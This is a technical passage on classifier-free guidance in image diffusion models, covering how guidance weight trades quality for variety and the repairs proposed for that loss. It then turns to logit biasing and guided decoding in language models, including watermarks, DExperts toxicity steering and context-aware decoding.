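For newer text-to-image models, the best weight also depends on the measure of quality, and it varies over a wider range. Backour, Lukoianov and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance as Variance Matching*, tested 42 weights on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and scored 10,000 pictures at each. Recall was best at a weight of 1, the lowest they tried, and the CLIP score was best at 11.5. The table also gives the weights that were best on other measures, and the published default of 4.5.

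| Guidance weight | Chosen because | FID | Precision | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | Best FID | 13.40 | 0.665 | 0.261 |
| 2.4 | Best FID when a newer network (DINOv2) reads the images | 15.60 | 0.722 | 0.268 |
| 4.1 | Best precision | 20.10 | 0.751 | 0.271 |
| 4.5 | Published default | 20.58 | 0.744 | 0.272 |
| 11.5 | Best CLIP score | 23.26 | 0.722 | 0.274 |

Raising the guidance weight from 1.6 to 4.5 produced about four-fifths of the CLIP score gain seen between 1.6 and 11.5. Above 4.1, precision also fell, so individual pictures became less realistic while adherence to the prompt improved very little.

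*Guidance Matters* (2026) reports both prompt alignment and diversity for SDXL on the OneIG-Bench test prompts. As the guidance weight increased from 5.5 to 8, the alignment score rose from 0.564 to 0.594 and the diversity score fell from 0.440 to 0.417. From 8 to 10, alignment stayed at 0.594 and diversity fell to 0.404. On these two scores alone, over-steering starts at about 8. However, a separate score for prompts that require reasoning still improved between 8 and 10, from 0.205 to 0.223.

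Published defaults mostly lie well above the weights that are best for FID or recall. Backour and colleagues list these, all counted as $\gamma$:

| Model | Output | Default weight |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Images | 7.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Images | 4.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | Images | 3.5 |
| FLUX.2 [klein] 4B, base version | Images | 4 |
| Wan2.1 1.3B | Video | 5 |
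| CogVideoX-2B | Video | 6 |
| Stable Video Diffusion | Video | 1 in the first frame, rising to 3 in the last |
| Stable Audio Open | Audio | 7 |

Developers rarely document how they chose their default guidance weights. The default for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium is not the best setting on any measure in the sweep. Backour and colleagues suspect that developers mostly choose by looking at the pictures.

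### When the weight becomes an input

Guidance distillation removes the separate guidance step in some models. Developers train a second network, the student, to reproduce in one run what the original network produces with two runs and an extrapolation. The student takes the guidance weight as an input, along with the prompt.

Sampling from the distilled student takes half as many network runs, but the operator loses some control. The student produces no unconditional estimate, so the operator can't change the extrapolation itself. The guidance weight also becomes an input whose effect the student learned in training, rather than a multiplier in a formula, and values outside the training range may have unpredictable effects.

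FLUX.1-dev, from Black Forest Labs, is a distilled model trained to copy guided output. *Images Talk Back* (2026) set the model's built-in guidance to 1 for runs without classifier-free guidance. For runs with an explicit weight of 3.5, it used a "de-distilled" version, which accepts ordinary guidance again. There is no obvious reason for distillation to bring back variety, since the model learns from output that was already guided.

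### Why raters and preference scores favour heavy guidance

People seem to prefer stronger guidance than gives the best FID. Backour and colleagues showed 41 people pairs of images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, made from the same caption and starting noise, without revealing the settings. They converted the 1,458 votes into Elo ratings. A weight of 4.14, calculated with their own formula, scored 1,048, compared with 985 for 2.4 and 874 for 1.6, the best weight for FID. The 174-point gap between 4.14 and 1.6 implies that people would prefer the stronger setting in about 73% of comparisons. The lead over 2.4 is less certain because the error ranges overlap. The study was informal and tested no constant weight above 4.14, so it doesn't show at what weight people start to dislike stronger guidance.

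Raters who compare single pictures can't see a loss of variety across a model's images. They can therefore favour a guidance weight that reduces variety, even if every rater would value variety when shown it.

Developers often replace human raters with networks trained on people's past choices, such as HPS v2 and ImageReward. These networks also grade one picture at a time, and *Guidance Matters* finds that their scores tend to be biased toward high guidance weights. For the prompt "An astronaut riding a horse", SDXL's HPS v2 score rose from 31.5 at a weight of 5.5 to 32.6 at a weight of 20, although the picture looked visibly worse. Over a set of 100 prompts, most of the scores tested kept rising across this range, except for PickScore, another preference network, and a predictor that rates only how attractive a picture is.

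Part of the rise reflects better adherence to the prompt. On GenEval, a test of whether the requested objects, colours and positions appear, SDXL's score improved from 55.8% at a weight of 5.5 to 59.6% at about 14. Another part comes from colour saturation. The researchers took 20 real photographs from COCO and changed only their saturation. Scores rose significantly with saturation for 14 of the 20 photographs under HPS v2, and also for 14 under ImageReward.

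This bias can make a new guidance method look better than it is. *Guidance Matters* estimates a method's "effective weight" by measuring how far it moves the noise estimate along the usual difference between the conditional and unconditional predictions. Seven published methods run on SDXL had effective weights from about 6 to 15, while the ordinary guidance they were compared with had a weight of 5.5. One of them, Z-Sampling, beat ordinary guidance on HPS v2 for 90% of the prompts in one set. When the weight of ordinary guidance was raised to match Z-Sampling's, at 13.5, Z-Sampling still won for 74% of the prompts.

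The researchers also built an eighth method as a decoy. It blanks out half of the prompt's tokens at random to make an extra, weaker prediction to steer away from. On 3,200 prompts, the decoy's pictures had higher HPS v2 scores than those from ordinary guidance 67% of the time when ordinary guidance used a weight of 5.5, but only 47% of the time when it used 8.3, the decoy's effective weight.

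## Why strong guidance reduces variety, and the repairs

The usual explanation for the loss of variety is that guidance tilts the distribution of pictures. At each denoising step, the guided noise estimate follows the log-gradient of

$$p_t(x \mid c)^{\gamma}\, p_t(x)^{1-\gamma} \;\propto\; p_t(x)\, p_t(c \mid x)^{\gamma}$$

where $p_t$ is the distribution of pictures blended with the amount of noise at time $t$. The right-hand side is the same kind of tilt as in classifier guidance, with the guidance weight as the strength. It is natural to assume that the finished pictures follow the same formula at $t = 0$, and Ho and Salimans likened the effect of guidance to low-temperature sampling. But the assumption is false, and it can badly misjudge how much variety a given weight removes.

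### Why the sampler misses the tilted distribution

A diffusion sampler reaches a distribution only if its steps follow the noisy versions of that distribution. Getting the noisy versions of the tilted distribution requires tilting the distribution of clean pictures and then adding noise. Guidance tilts distributions that are already noisy, which gives a different result.

Bradley and Nakkiran (2024) work through a one-dimensional case in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*. The conditional and unconditional distributions are Gaussians centred on zero, with variances 1 and 2. At a weight of 3, the tilted distribution has variance 0.5, so adding noise of variance 1 gives 1.5. Adding the noise before tilting raises the two original variances to 2 and 3, and tilting then gives $1/(3/2 - 2/3) = 1.2$. The guided steps at this noise level are therefore based on a narrower distribution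 than they should be.

The final variance also depends on the sampler. DDPM adds fresh noise at every step, while DDIM adds none, so the starting noise alone determines the picture.

| Guidance weight | Tilted distribution, $\frac{2}{\gamma+1}$ | DDPM, $\frac{2-2^{2-2\gamma}}{2\gamma-1}$ | DDIM, $2^{1-\gamma}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| 7.5 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.011 |

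At a guidance scale of 7.5, the default for Stable Diffusion 1.5, DDIM's variance is about 21 times smaller than tilting predicts. The effect seems less extreme in real image models. Bradley and Nakkiran note that the two samplers appear to behave similarly in practice and leave the reason as an open question.

In the limit of very small steps, guided DDPM provably alternates between an ordinary, unguided denoising step and a step of Langevin dynamics, which moves the picture towards higher probability under a tilted distribution and adds a little noise. The power in this tilted distribution is $2\gamma - 1$ instead of $\gamma$, so a weight of 7.5 gives a power of 14. But a single Langevin step at each noise level is too few to reach that distribution, so the sampler sharpens its output less than the power suggests.

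Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, derive an exact expression for deterministic samplers such as DDIM:

$$\hat p(x) \;\propto\; p(x \mid c)^{\gamma}\,p(x)^{1-\gamma}\,\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{1}{2}\gamma(\gamma-1)\int g(s)^2\,\big\|\nabla \ln p_s(x_s \mid c) - \nabla \ln p_s(x_s)\big\|^2\,ds\Big)$$

Here $x_s$ is the path that leads to the finished picture $x$, and $g(s)^2$ is the rate at which the noising process adds noise at time $s$. The exponential penalizes paths through regions where the conditional and unconditional models disagree. The penalty disappears at $\gamma = 1$.

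They checked the formula on ten points spaced evenly around a circle. The condition gave four neighbouring points twice the probability of the other six. Tilting would keep those four equally common at any weight. With a constant weight of 3, though, the rarest of the four appeared 67% as often as the most common, and with a weight of 9 only 10% as often. The exact formula predicted the sampled distribution to within about 2% in total.

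The two points that nearly vanished were at the ends of the favoured group, next to the points that the condition made less likely. *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective* (2025) reports a similar pattern for guidance with a separate classifier, where stronger guidance pushes samples away from the boundary at which the classifier gives different classes similar probabilities. Stronger guidance is liable to remove valid pictures near such a boundary along with the ambiguous ones.

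### A detailed model guided by a crude one

Many theoretical studies treat the condition as selecting one cluster from a larger mixture, which makes the unconditional model more detailed than the conditional one. Pfrommer and colleagues argue that in practice the conditional model is more detailed. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself*, where one ImageNet model has an FID of 2.56 with labels and 11.67 without them.

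Pfrommer and colleagues therefore represent the conditional distribution as a mixture of Gaussians with weights $\pi_k$, means $\mu_k$ and a shared covariance $\Sigma$. The unconditional distribution is a single Gaussian with the same covariance, centred on $\bar\mu$, and all the $\mu_k$ are equally far from that centre. With a deterministic sampler, the guided distribution is then exactly

$$p_\gamma(x \mid c) = W_\gamma(x)\sum_k \pi_k\,\mathcal N\big(x;\ \bar\mu + \gamma(\mu_k - \bar\mu),\ \gamma\Sigma\big), \qquad W_\gamma(x) = \gamma^{n/2}\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\gamma-1}{2\gamma}\,\|z(x)\|^2\Big)$$

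where $n$ is the number of dimensions and $z(x)$ is the starting noise that leads to $x$, with its length measured relative to $\Sigma$.

The sum is the conditional distribution stretched so that each cluster lies $\gamma$ times as far from the centre, which exaggerates the features that set it apart. The factor $W_\gamma$ is largest at the picture the sampler produces from zero noise, and it pulls samples towards that picture. This happens because guidance multiplies the sampler's movements by $\gamma$ but leaves the starting noise unchanged. Starting noise with $\gamma$ times the usual variance would produce the full stretched mixture, but ordinary noise is too close to zero, so the outputs crowd towards the zero-noise picture.

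Their one-dimensional example has two equally likely modes at −3 and 3, each with variance 1, and an unconditional Gaussian with variance 1 centred on 0. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable, a starting noise $z$ leads to the output $x$ that satisfies

$$\tfrac12\Big[\Phi\Big(\frac{x-3\gamma}{\sqrt\gamma}\Big) + \Phi\Big(\frac{x+3\gamma}{\sqrt\gamma}\Big)\Big] = \Phi\Big(\frac{z}{\sqrt\gamma}\Big)$$

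With a weight of 10 and a starting noise of 0.67, the median among positive draws, the right-hand side is $\Phi(0.213) = 0.584$. The matching output is about 27, compared with a stretched mode at 30. The table gives results for the upper mode at all four of their weights, and the lower mode mirrors it.

| Guidance weight | Centre of the stretched mode | Median output | Middle 95% of outputs | Middle 95% without the pull |
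|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3.0 | 1.0 to 5.0 | 1.0 to 5.0 |
| 3 | 9 | 8.1 | 5.2 to 10.5 | 5.6 to 12.4 |
| 10 | 30 | 27.0 | 22.4 to 30.2 | 23.8 to 36.2 |
| 20 | 60 | 54.7 | 48.7 to 58.7 | 51.2 to 68.8 |

The modes move outwards almost in proportion to the weight, but they lose their outer tails. At a weight of 20, hardly any outputs reach the centre of their stretched mode. The spread within each mode grows, but more slowly than the outputs' distance from the overall centre, so the outputs become more alike relative to that distance.

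Both modes keep half of the samples here because a noise value of zero leads to 0, midway between them. Suppose the lower mode starts with 40% of the probability and the upper with 60%. Zero noise then leads into the upper mode, and the same calculation gives the lower mode 33% of the samples at a weight of 3, 21% at 10 and 13% at 20. Tilting would leave it with 23%, under 2% and almost nothing at those weights. Tilting therefore overestimates the collapse in this case and underestimates it on the circle.

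Pfrommer and colleagues also prove a limit on how tightly samples can concentrate. Around the zero-noise picture, $W_\gamma$ never falls off faster than a bell curve with variance $\gamma/(\gamma-1)$, in units of one original cluster's variance. This variance is always more than 1, so $W_\gamma$ never shrinks to a single point, however large the weight. The limit doesn't guarantee that every mode survives. In the 40–60 example, the smaller mode's share falls towards zero as the weight grows, because the stretching moves that mode further from the zero-noise picture.

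They looked for both effects in Stable Diffusion 1.5, the 9-billion-parameter version of FLUX.2 [klein] and ImageNet models they trained themselves. For each prompt or class, they generated 10,000 pictures at every weight, up to 12. As the weight rose, clusters of similar pictures moved outwards along the predicted directions but not along random ones. Some movement along the predicted directions was inevitable, because they were taken partly from the pictures at weight 12. The clusters also became skewed inwards, as the formula predicts, which is better evidence.

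Testing the pull itself was harder because the networks were not trained on all-zero noise and often produced badly distorted pictures from it. The researchers instead used random noise with the coarse structure removed and the fine grain kept. They chose prompts with two plausible outcomes, such as an animal facing left or right, and had a vision-language model label the pictures from 512 starting noises. The outcome that appeared in pictures made from the filtered noise became more common as the guidance weight rose, but the other one persisted. The main results cover the five prompts with the largest increases, so they support the direction of the effect but are weak evidence of its typical size.

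The exact formula assumes perfectly trained networks and an unconditional distribution no wider than a single cluster, which is unrealistic. Pfrommer and colleagues add that their model may no longer apply if unconditional generators become much better.

### Does the effect vanish in high dimensions?

Pavasovic, Verbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Classifier-Free Guidance*, reach a very different conclusion from the more traditional set-up. They model the unconditional distribution as a mixture of two classes centred at $+m$ and $-m$ in $d$ dimensions, and the condition selects one of them. The distance between the centres grows with $\sqrt d$.

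Early in sampling, the noisy picture could still become either class, and guidance pushes it towards the requested one. At a later point, called the speciation time, its class is settled. From then on, the other class has almost no probability near the picture, so the unconditional estimate is practically equal to the conditional one, and the difference that guidance multiplies is close to zero. The remaining steps then correct the early push. In infinitely many dimensions, the final samples follow the conditional distribution exactly, whatever the guidance weight.

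When the number of dimensions $d$ is finite, guidance still makes the class mean overshoot by a relative amount of order $1/\sqrt d$ and shrinks the variance. In simulations with a guidance weight of 16, the overshoot was obvious in 2 dimensions and practically absent in 200.

Both theories predict that guidance exaggerates a class and reduces the variety within it, and both predict more complicated results than tilting. They differ on whether the effects last, because they make opposite assumptions about the unconditional model. One assumes that this model captures every class in detail, so its predictions match the conditional model's once the class is settled. The other assumes that it captures only a blurred average, in which case the two models' predictions keep differing and guidance keeps changing the picture.

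Experience with real models fits better with guidance having lasting effects. Stable Diffusion compresses a 512-pixel picture to 16,384 numbers, so the $1/\sqrt d$ rule, taken literally, would put the overshoot below 1%, yet users see large changes at ordinary guidance weights. Images may vary along far fewer than 16,384 directions, in which case the rule would predict a larger overshoot. Pavasovic and colleagues found that the gap between the conditional and unconditional estimates rises and then falls in four families of image models, as their theory predicts. But they rescaled the curves to run from 0 to 1, so the curves show when guidance acts most, not whether its late effect is negligible.

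### Guiding only at some noise levels

If guidance in the early steps causes much of the loss of variety, the simplest repair is to leave it out of those steps. Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues (2024) demonstrate the problem in *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality*, using perfect denoisers and a conditional distribution with two modes. A guidance weight of 6 at every step pushed the samples far outside the data early on, and one mode almost disappeared. Switching guidance off at high noise levels restored that mode, while switching it off at low noise levels changed little but saved computation.

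In full-size models, they found that guidance at high noise levels pushes samples towards a handful of "template images" for each prompt. They therefore used a weight above 1 only in the middle of the process. On 512-pixel ImageNet, this improved the FID of the largest model they tested, EDM2-XXL, from 1.81 to 1.40. The best setting applied guidance at only 6 of the 32 steps, which allowed a weight of 2.0 instead of the 1.2 used when guiding every step. The FID of the smaller EDM2-S improved from 2.23 to 1.68. The gain came mostly from better recall, with little change in precision.

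Limiting guidance to an interval of noise levels adds two settings to tune, the lower and upper limits. For EDM2-XXL, the best interval was 0.19 to 1.61 when judged by FID, but 0.60 to 5.00 when judged using DINOv2 features. The researchers searched a full grid of guidance weights and limits, though they suggest that users can find the upper limit first and then the lower one. The best interval for EDM2-S stayed the same when they halved or doubled the number of sampling steps.

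Text-to-image models seem to benefit less consistently from limiting guidance to an interval of steps. Pavasovic and colleagues confirmed most of the FID gain on ImageNet, but on one text-to-image model FID barely changed, from 8.6 to 8.58, and recall fell from 0.562 to 0.553. On another, guidance at every step worked better than any interval they tried.

### Weights that change during sampling

A schedule is a gentler version of the same idea, with a weight that varies over time. Jiang and Ma derive one from their exact formula. If the formula is rewritten relative to the conditional distribution, the contribution of each moment is proportional to $\beta(t)\,(\gamma(t) - 1)$, where $\beta(t)$ is the rate at which the noising process adds noise. In a standard set-up $\beta$ rises from 0.1 to 20. A constant weight therefore counts about 200 times as much at the noisiest moment as at the cleanest.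 Their schedule is

$$\gamma(t) = 1 + C\,(\bar\gamma - 1)\,\frac{(1-\bar\alpha_t)\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}{\beta(t)}$$

where $\bar\gamma$ is the nominal weight and $\bar\alpha_t$ is the share of the noisy picture's variance that comes from the clean image. Dividing by $\beta(t)$ evens out the contributions. The factor $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ reduces guidance while the picture is still almost pure noise, and $1-\bar\alpha_t$ reduces it near the end, where small errors by the network would have large effects. The constant $C$ keeps the average weight at $\bar\gamma$.

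On the circle, a version without the last factor nearly removed the imbalance. At a weight of 9, the rarest favoured point appeared 81% as often as the most common one, compared with 10% under constant guidance. Results on Stable Diffusion 1.5 were more mixed. Each setting in the table used 1,000 captions and only 8 network evaluations per picture. The Vendi score was calculated from 16 pictures for each of 100 prompts. For comparison, real photographs have an average saturation of 0.33.

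| Nominal weight | FID, constant | FID, schedule | Saturation, constant | Saturation, schedule | Vendi, constant | Vendi, schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 74.4 | 77.3 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 6.54 | 6.81 |
| 7 | 67.7 | 67.9 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 5.40 | 5.71 |
| 15 | 71.6 | 70.6 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 5.27 | 5.22 |
| 23 | 82.3 | 74.5 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 5.67 | 5.24 |

The schedule is clearly better at very high weights, and its main practical benefit is to limit the harm from setting the weight too high. (Constant guidance has the higher Vendi score at 23, but Jiang and Ma attribute such increases to distortions that the score counts as variety.) The advantage is small for someone who can choose a lower constant weight. Constant guidance at 7 and the schedule at 11 have nearly the same CLIP scores, 31.29 and 31.27, and similar Vendi scores, 5.40 and 5.34. Much of the schedule's extra variety at a given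 nominal weight therefore comes from weaker guidance.

Pavasovic and colleagues instead multiply the multiplier by the size of the gap between the two estimates, raised to the power $-\alpha$. This adds one setting, $\alpha$, and improved both FID and recall on all five models they tested. On EDM2-S, FID went from 2.23 to 1.86 and recall from 0.582 to 0.600. The gains on text-to-image models were smaller. In one case, FID went from 8.6 to 8.3.

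Kynkäänniemi and colleagues tried tapering the weight towards the ends of their interval and found no improvement over an abrupt switch, so the exact shape of a schedule may not matter much.

### A weaker version of the same model

Karras and colleagues trace the problem to the unconditional model. They argue that ordinary guidance moves pictures both towards the label and away from the mistakes of a poorer model. The second effect improves quality, because diffusion models are trained to cover every training example and so produce strange pictures in regions they have learned badly. A weaker model makes similar but larger mistakes, so the difference between the two models' estimates points towards better pictures.

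Their method, autoguidance, keeps only the second effect. It replaces the unconditional model with a smaller or less-trained version of the main model and gives both models the same label. On a branching two-dimensional pattern, ordinary guidance with a weight of 4 removed the outliers but dropped whole branches, while autoguidance removed them and kept the branches. On ImageNet, autoguidance reached an FID of 1.01 at 64 pixels and 1.25 at 512 pixels, the latter better than the 1.40 from interval guidance.

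The weaker model used as a guide must have flaws compatible with those of the model it guides. In one test, researchers randomly switched off 5% of a model's units, a technique called dropout, which worsened its FID from 2.56 to 4.98. Guiding it with a copy that had 10% dropout and an FID of 15.00 brought the FID back to 2.55. The weaker copy was useful as a guide because it had more of the same damage.

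Autoguidance requires someone to train or keep a second model, which many users of published models don't have. *In-situ Autoguidance* (2025) proposes replacing the second model with another run of the main model with dropout switched on. Autoguidance also lacks the direct push towards the prompt that ordinary guidance supplies, because both of the estimates it compares use the same prompt. Someone whose main problem is poor adherence to the prompt would still need that push.

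### Removing the part that oversaturates

The projection method of Sadat, Hilliges and Weber is one of two repairs that deal with colour and contrast more than variety. It splits the guidance difference into a part parallel to the conditional prediction and a part perpendicular to it. The parallel part mostly amplifies values the picture already has, like a contrast control, so the method reduces it and keeps the perpendicular part.

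Song and Lai argue that small, steady pushes to broad areas of colour accumulate. To counter this, at each step their method finds the places where the broad colour signal has changed little and halves the signal there before applying guidance. They justify the halving by saying that about two-thirds of places fall below their threshold, the mean change plus one standard deviation. Under the normal distribution they assume, the share would be 84%, so the factor of one half is a rule of thumb.

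| Model and guidance weight | FID, plain guidance | FID, projection | FID, low-frequency fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, 5 | 37.5 | 39.4 | 38.7 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, 15 | 39.9 | 37.5 | 33.8 |
| SDXL, 5 | 91.4 | 92.5 | 91.7 |
| SDXL, 15 | 112.7 | 105.8 | 94.2 |

Both fixes help at a weight of 15 but slightly worsen FID at 5, where there is less oversaturation to remove. On SDXL at 15, the low-frequency fix also lowered the CLIP score from 17.4 to 17.2. Even with the fix, SDXL's FID at 15 was worse than with plain guidance at 5, so lowering the weight would have been simpler. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the fix at 15 beat plain guidance at either weight. Song and Lai did not measure variety separately.

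### Choosing the starting noise

The analysis by Pfrommer and colleagues suggests another repair, which is to start from wider noise so that fewer samples crowd towards the centre. They tried noise with up to four times the usual variance. The pictures varied more in layout and style but had significant artefacts, because the network had not been trained on such noise.

Li, Liu and Kawaguchi (2026), in *Initialization is Half the Battle*, look for better starting points within the usual noise. For a given noise $x_T$, they compare the model's first guess at the clean picture with the prompt to its first guess without it. A large distance $U$ between these guesses means a strong pull from the prompt. Across 1,000 prompts, a larger average $U$ went with a lower Vendi score (a rank correlation of −0.4). Their method, DivIn, therefore samples starting noise from

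$$p(x_T) \;\propto\; e^{-\tau U(x_T)}\;\mathcal N(x_T;\,0,\,I)$$

which is again a tilt, with $-U$ as the score and $\tau$ as the strength. In practice the program draws ordinary noise and takes one Langevin step. The step lowers $U$, pulls the noise slightly towards zero and adds some fresh randomness. The last two parts keep the result close to noise that the network can handle.

With Stable Diffusion 1.4 on ImageNet classes, DivIn raised recall from 0.503 to 0.569 and the Vendi score from 4.27 to 4.69, while precision fell from 0.833 to 0.825. Generation took about 3% longer. For the prompt "Van Gogh painting", the standard model kept returning near-copies of one famous work, and DivIn added other paintings in the same style. A larger $\tau$ gives more variety but lowers precision. Raising it from 0.6 to 1.0 increased recall to 0.607 and cut precision to 0.807. The method also needs a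 backward pass through the network, and its results vary more from run to run.

Li and colleagues' comparison with interval guidance only weakly supports their claim that DivIn adds variety that other repairs miss. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, interval guidance reached a recall of 0.564 alone and 0.576 with DivIn, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with four pictures per prompt, DivIn alone raised the Vendi score from 1.80 to 1.86, interval guidance alone raised it to 1.96, and the two together raised it to 1.97.

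## Logit biases and guided decoding in language models

Image guidance multiplies the difference between two predictions at every denoising step. The same operation works on a language model's logits at every token. The simplest version adds a fixed bias to the logits of chosen tokens, and its effect depends heavily on the next-token probabilities before the bias is added.

### The same bias in different contexts

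Because a bias of $b$ multiplies the odds by $e^b$, a token with probability $p$ ends up with

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^b}{1-p+p\,e^b}$$

The formula also covers a group of tokens that all receive the bias, with $p$ as their combined probability.

| Probability before | After a bias of 2 | After a bias of 5 | After a bias of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 13% | 96% |
| 5% | 28% | 89% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 88% | 99.3% | over 99.99% |

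Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* that "Obama" almost always follows "Barack". If all the other continuations together have a 0.1% chance, adding 2 to each of their logits still leaves "Obama" with a probability above 99%. If the biased words already have half the probability, the same bias raises their combined probability to 88%.

*Optimizing watermarks for large language models* (2023) writes the increase as

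$$p' - p = \frac{p(1-p)(e^b-1)}{1-p+p\,e^b}$$

Adding a bias $b$ to a token's logit changes its probability most when that probability starts at $p = 1/(1+e^{b/2})$. A bias of 2 therefore has its greatest effect on tokens that start at 27%, which it raises to 73%. It mostly promotes tokens that were already fairly likely.

This makes a fixed bias awkward to set. Giving a 0.1% word an even chance takes a bias of 6.9, but that bias would also raise a 20% word to 99.6%. One way out is to recompute the bias for each token. *Watermarkability* (2026) uses a controller that applies the smallest bias needed to bring a set of tokens up to a target probability $\tau$. Solving the first formula for $b$ gives

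$$b = \ln\frac{\tau\,(1-p)}{(1-\tau)\,p}$$

or zero if the set is already there. For a target of 99%, the bias is 4.6 when the set starts at 50% and 11.5 when it starts at 0.1%. Adherence is then nearly constant, but the damage isn't: the KL divergence is 0.6 nats in the first case and 6.8 in the second. The paper therefore also trains an adapter, a small add-on to the model, to make suitable words from the set more likely before the controller acts. With both parts, at least 99.8% of sampled tokens came from the intended set on both models tested.

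### Expert and anti-expert models

For qualities such as toxicity, which no fixed list of tokens can capture, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, compute the bias with two extra language models. They train an expert on text with the wanted quality and an anti-expert on text without it. At each step all the models read the text so far, and the program adds the difference between the two specialists' logits to those of the main model:

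$$z' = z + \alpha\,(z^{+} - z^{-})$$

The method multiplies each token's probability by $(P^+/P^-)^\alpha$ and renormalises, which is tilting one token at a time. With $\alpha = 2$, if the expert gives a word a probability of 1% and the anti-expert gives it 4%, the word's weight falls by a factor of 16 compared with a word that both give the same probability.

Strong steering can make an implausible token likely, because the ratio of two small probabilities can be enormous. Suppose the main model gives a token a probability of 0.001%, and the expert gives it 100 times the probability that the anti-expert does. If the other tokens' scores stay the same, its probability rises to about 9% at $\alpha = 2$ and 91% at $\alpha = 3$. To guard against this, DExperts first discards all tokens outside the main model's nucleus, the smallest set of tokens that together have 90% of the probability. The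 expert and anti-expert can then only change the relative probabilities of tokens within that set.

To reduce toxicity, Liu and colleagues steered GPT-2 Large with specialists they had trained on about 160,000 toxic and 1.4 million non-toxic online comments. They generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each of 10,000 harmless prompts. Perspective API, a commercial toxicity classifier, scored the results. The last column of the table measures diversity as the number of distinct three-word sequences relative to the length of the text.

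| Method | Chance of a toxic text among 25 | Perplexity | Distinct three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 0.520 | 25.5 | 0.85 |
| Expert and anti-expert, $\alpha = 2$ | 0.128 | 32.4 | 0.84 |
| Anti-expert only, $\alpha = 2$ | 0.191 | 52.0 | 0.73 |

The full method cut toxicity by three-quarters with a moderate loss of fluency, though human raters found its text as fluent as GPT-2's. The version without an expert, which only subtracts the anti-expert's logits from the main model's, did worse on every measure, probably because the subtraction suppresses more than toxicity. A model trained on toxic comments is more toxic than GPT-2 and also sounds more like a comment section, and the subtraction pushes against both. Adding an expert trained on the same kind of comments cancels much of the push against the comment-section style.

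Liu and colleagues also steered sentiment, using specialists trained on film reviews and $\alpha = 3.2$. They chose this value because increasing it further reduced fluency more and shifted sentiment less. On neutral prompts, the share of positive continuations rose from 50% to 94%, and perplexity rose from 29 to 46. On prompts that GPT-2 always continued negatively, only 36% of continuations became positive. The strength needed can therefore vary widely between prompts.

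Diversity hardly changed in the sentiment test either, but counting distinct word sequences would not reveal whether all 25 continuations made the same point in different words. With specialists as large as the main model, the method also took 0.33 seconds per continuation instead of 0.09.

### Guidance for text

Classifier-free guidance needs no specialists, since the model serves as its own comparison. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, run a language model once with the prompt $c$ and once without it, and extrapolate:

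$$\ln \hat P(w) \;=\; \ln P(w) + \gamma\,\big[\ln P(w \mid c) - \ln P(w)\big] + \text{constant}$$

Both predictions also use the text generated so far, and $\gamma$ has the same meaning as it does for images. Unlike an image model, a language model needs no special training to predict without the prompt.

At $\gamma = 1.5$, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model's score rose from 73.6% to 81.3% on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, but fell from 56.0% to 52.7% on TriviaQA's trivia questions. Guidance also concentrated the next-token distribution, lowering its average entropy from 5.4 to 4.7 in another model, Falcon-7B.

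The effect on diversity is easiest to see in programming. HumanEval consists of 164 small Python tasks, with tests to check each generated program. The table gives the share of tasks that CodeGen-350M, a small code-generation model, solved in one attempt and in at least one of 100 attempts.

| Guidance weight | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0% | 22.0% |
| 1.1 | 11.8% | 20.1% |
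| 1.25 | 11.4% | 18.9% |
| 1.5 | 10.9% | 18.3% |
| 2 | 8.6% | 17.6% |

A guidance weight of 1.1 gave the best score for a single attempt, but even this weight lowered the score over 100 attempts by two points. Sanchez and colleagues found many tasks that the model solved occasionally without guidance but never with it. A weight of 1.1 therefore suits someone who runs the model once, but guidance is better left off when someone can test 100 programs and keep one that works.

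High guidance weights also led larger models to give fewer correct answers when they reasoned step by step through maths problems, though the answers still had the required format.

For chatbots, a much higher weight worked well. Sanchez and colleagues replaced the empty prompt with the chatbot's default instructions, so that guidance amplified only what an edited instruction added, such as a request for a sad reply. At a weight of 3, people preferred the guided reply for following the instruction 75% of the time, and it was no less relevant to the user's question. Relevance began to fall at 4. The study collected 611 votes across six weights, about 100 each, so the best weight is approximate. It may be higher for chatbots because two similar instructions differ less than a prompt and no prompt.

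### Contrasting predictions with and without a document

The same extrapolation can make a model rely more on a document than on what it learned in training. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, compare predictions for a question $x$ with and without a supporting document $c$:

$$\text{logits} = (1+\alpha)\,\mathrm{logit}(y \mid c, x) - \alpha\,\mathrm{logit}(y \mid x)$$

Their $\alpha$ is the guidance weight minus 1, so $\alpha = 0.5$ corresponds to a guidance weight of 1.5. In their example, the document says that Argentina won the football World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but the model still answers that the country has won it twice. Suppose "two" has a probability of 50% with the document and 80% without it, while "three" has 40% and 5%. At $\alpha = 1$, the unnormalized probabilities become $0.5^2/0.8 = 0.31$ and $0.4^2/0.05 = 3.2$, so "three" is about ten times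 as likely as "two".

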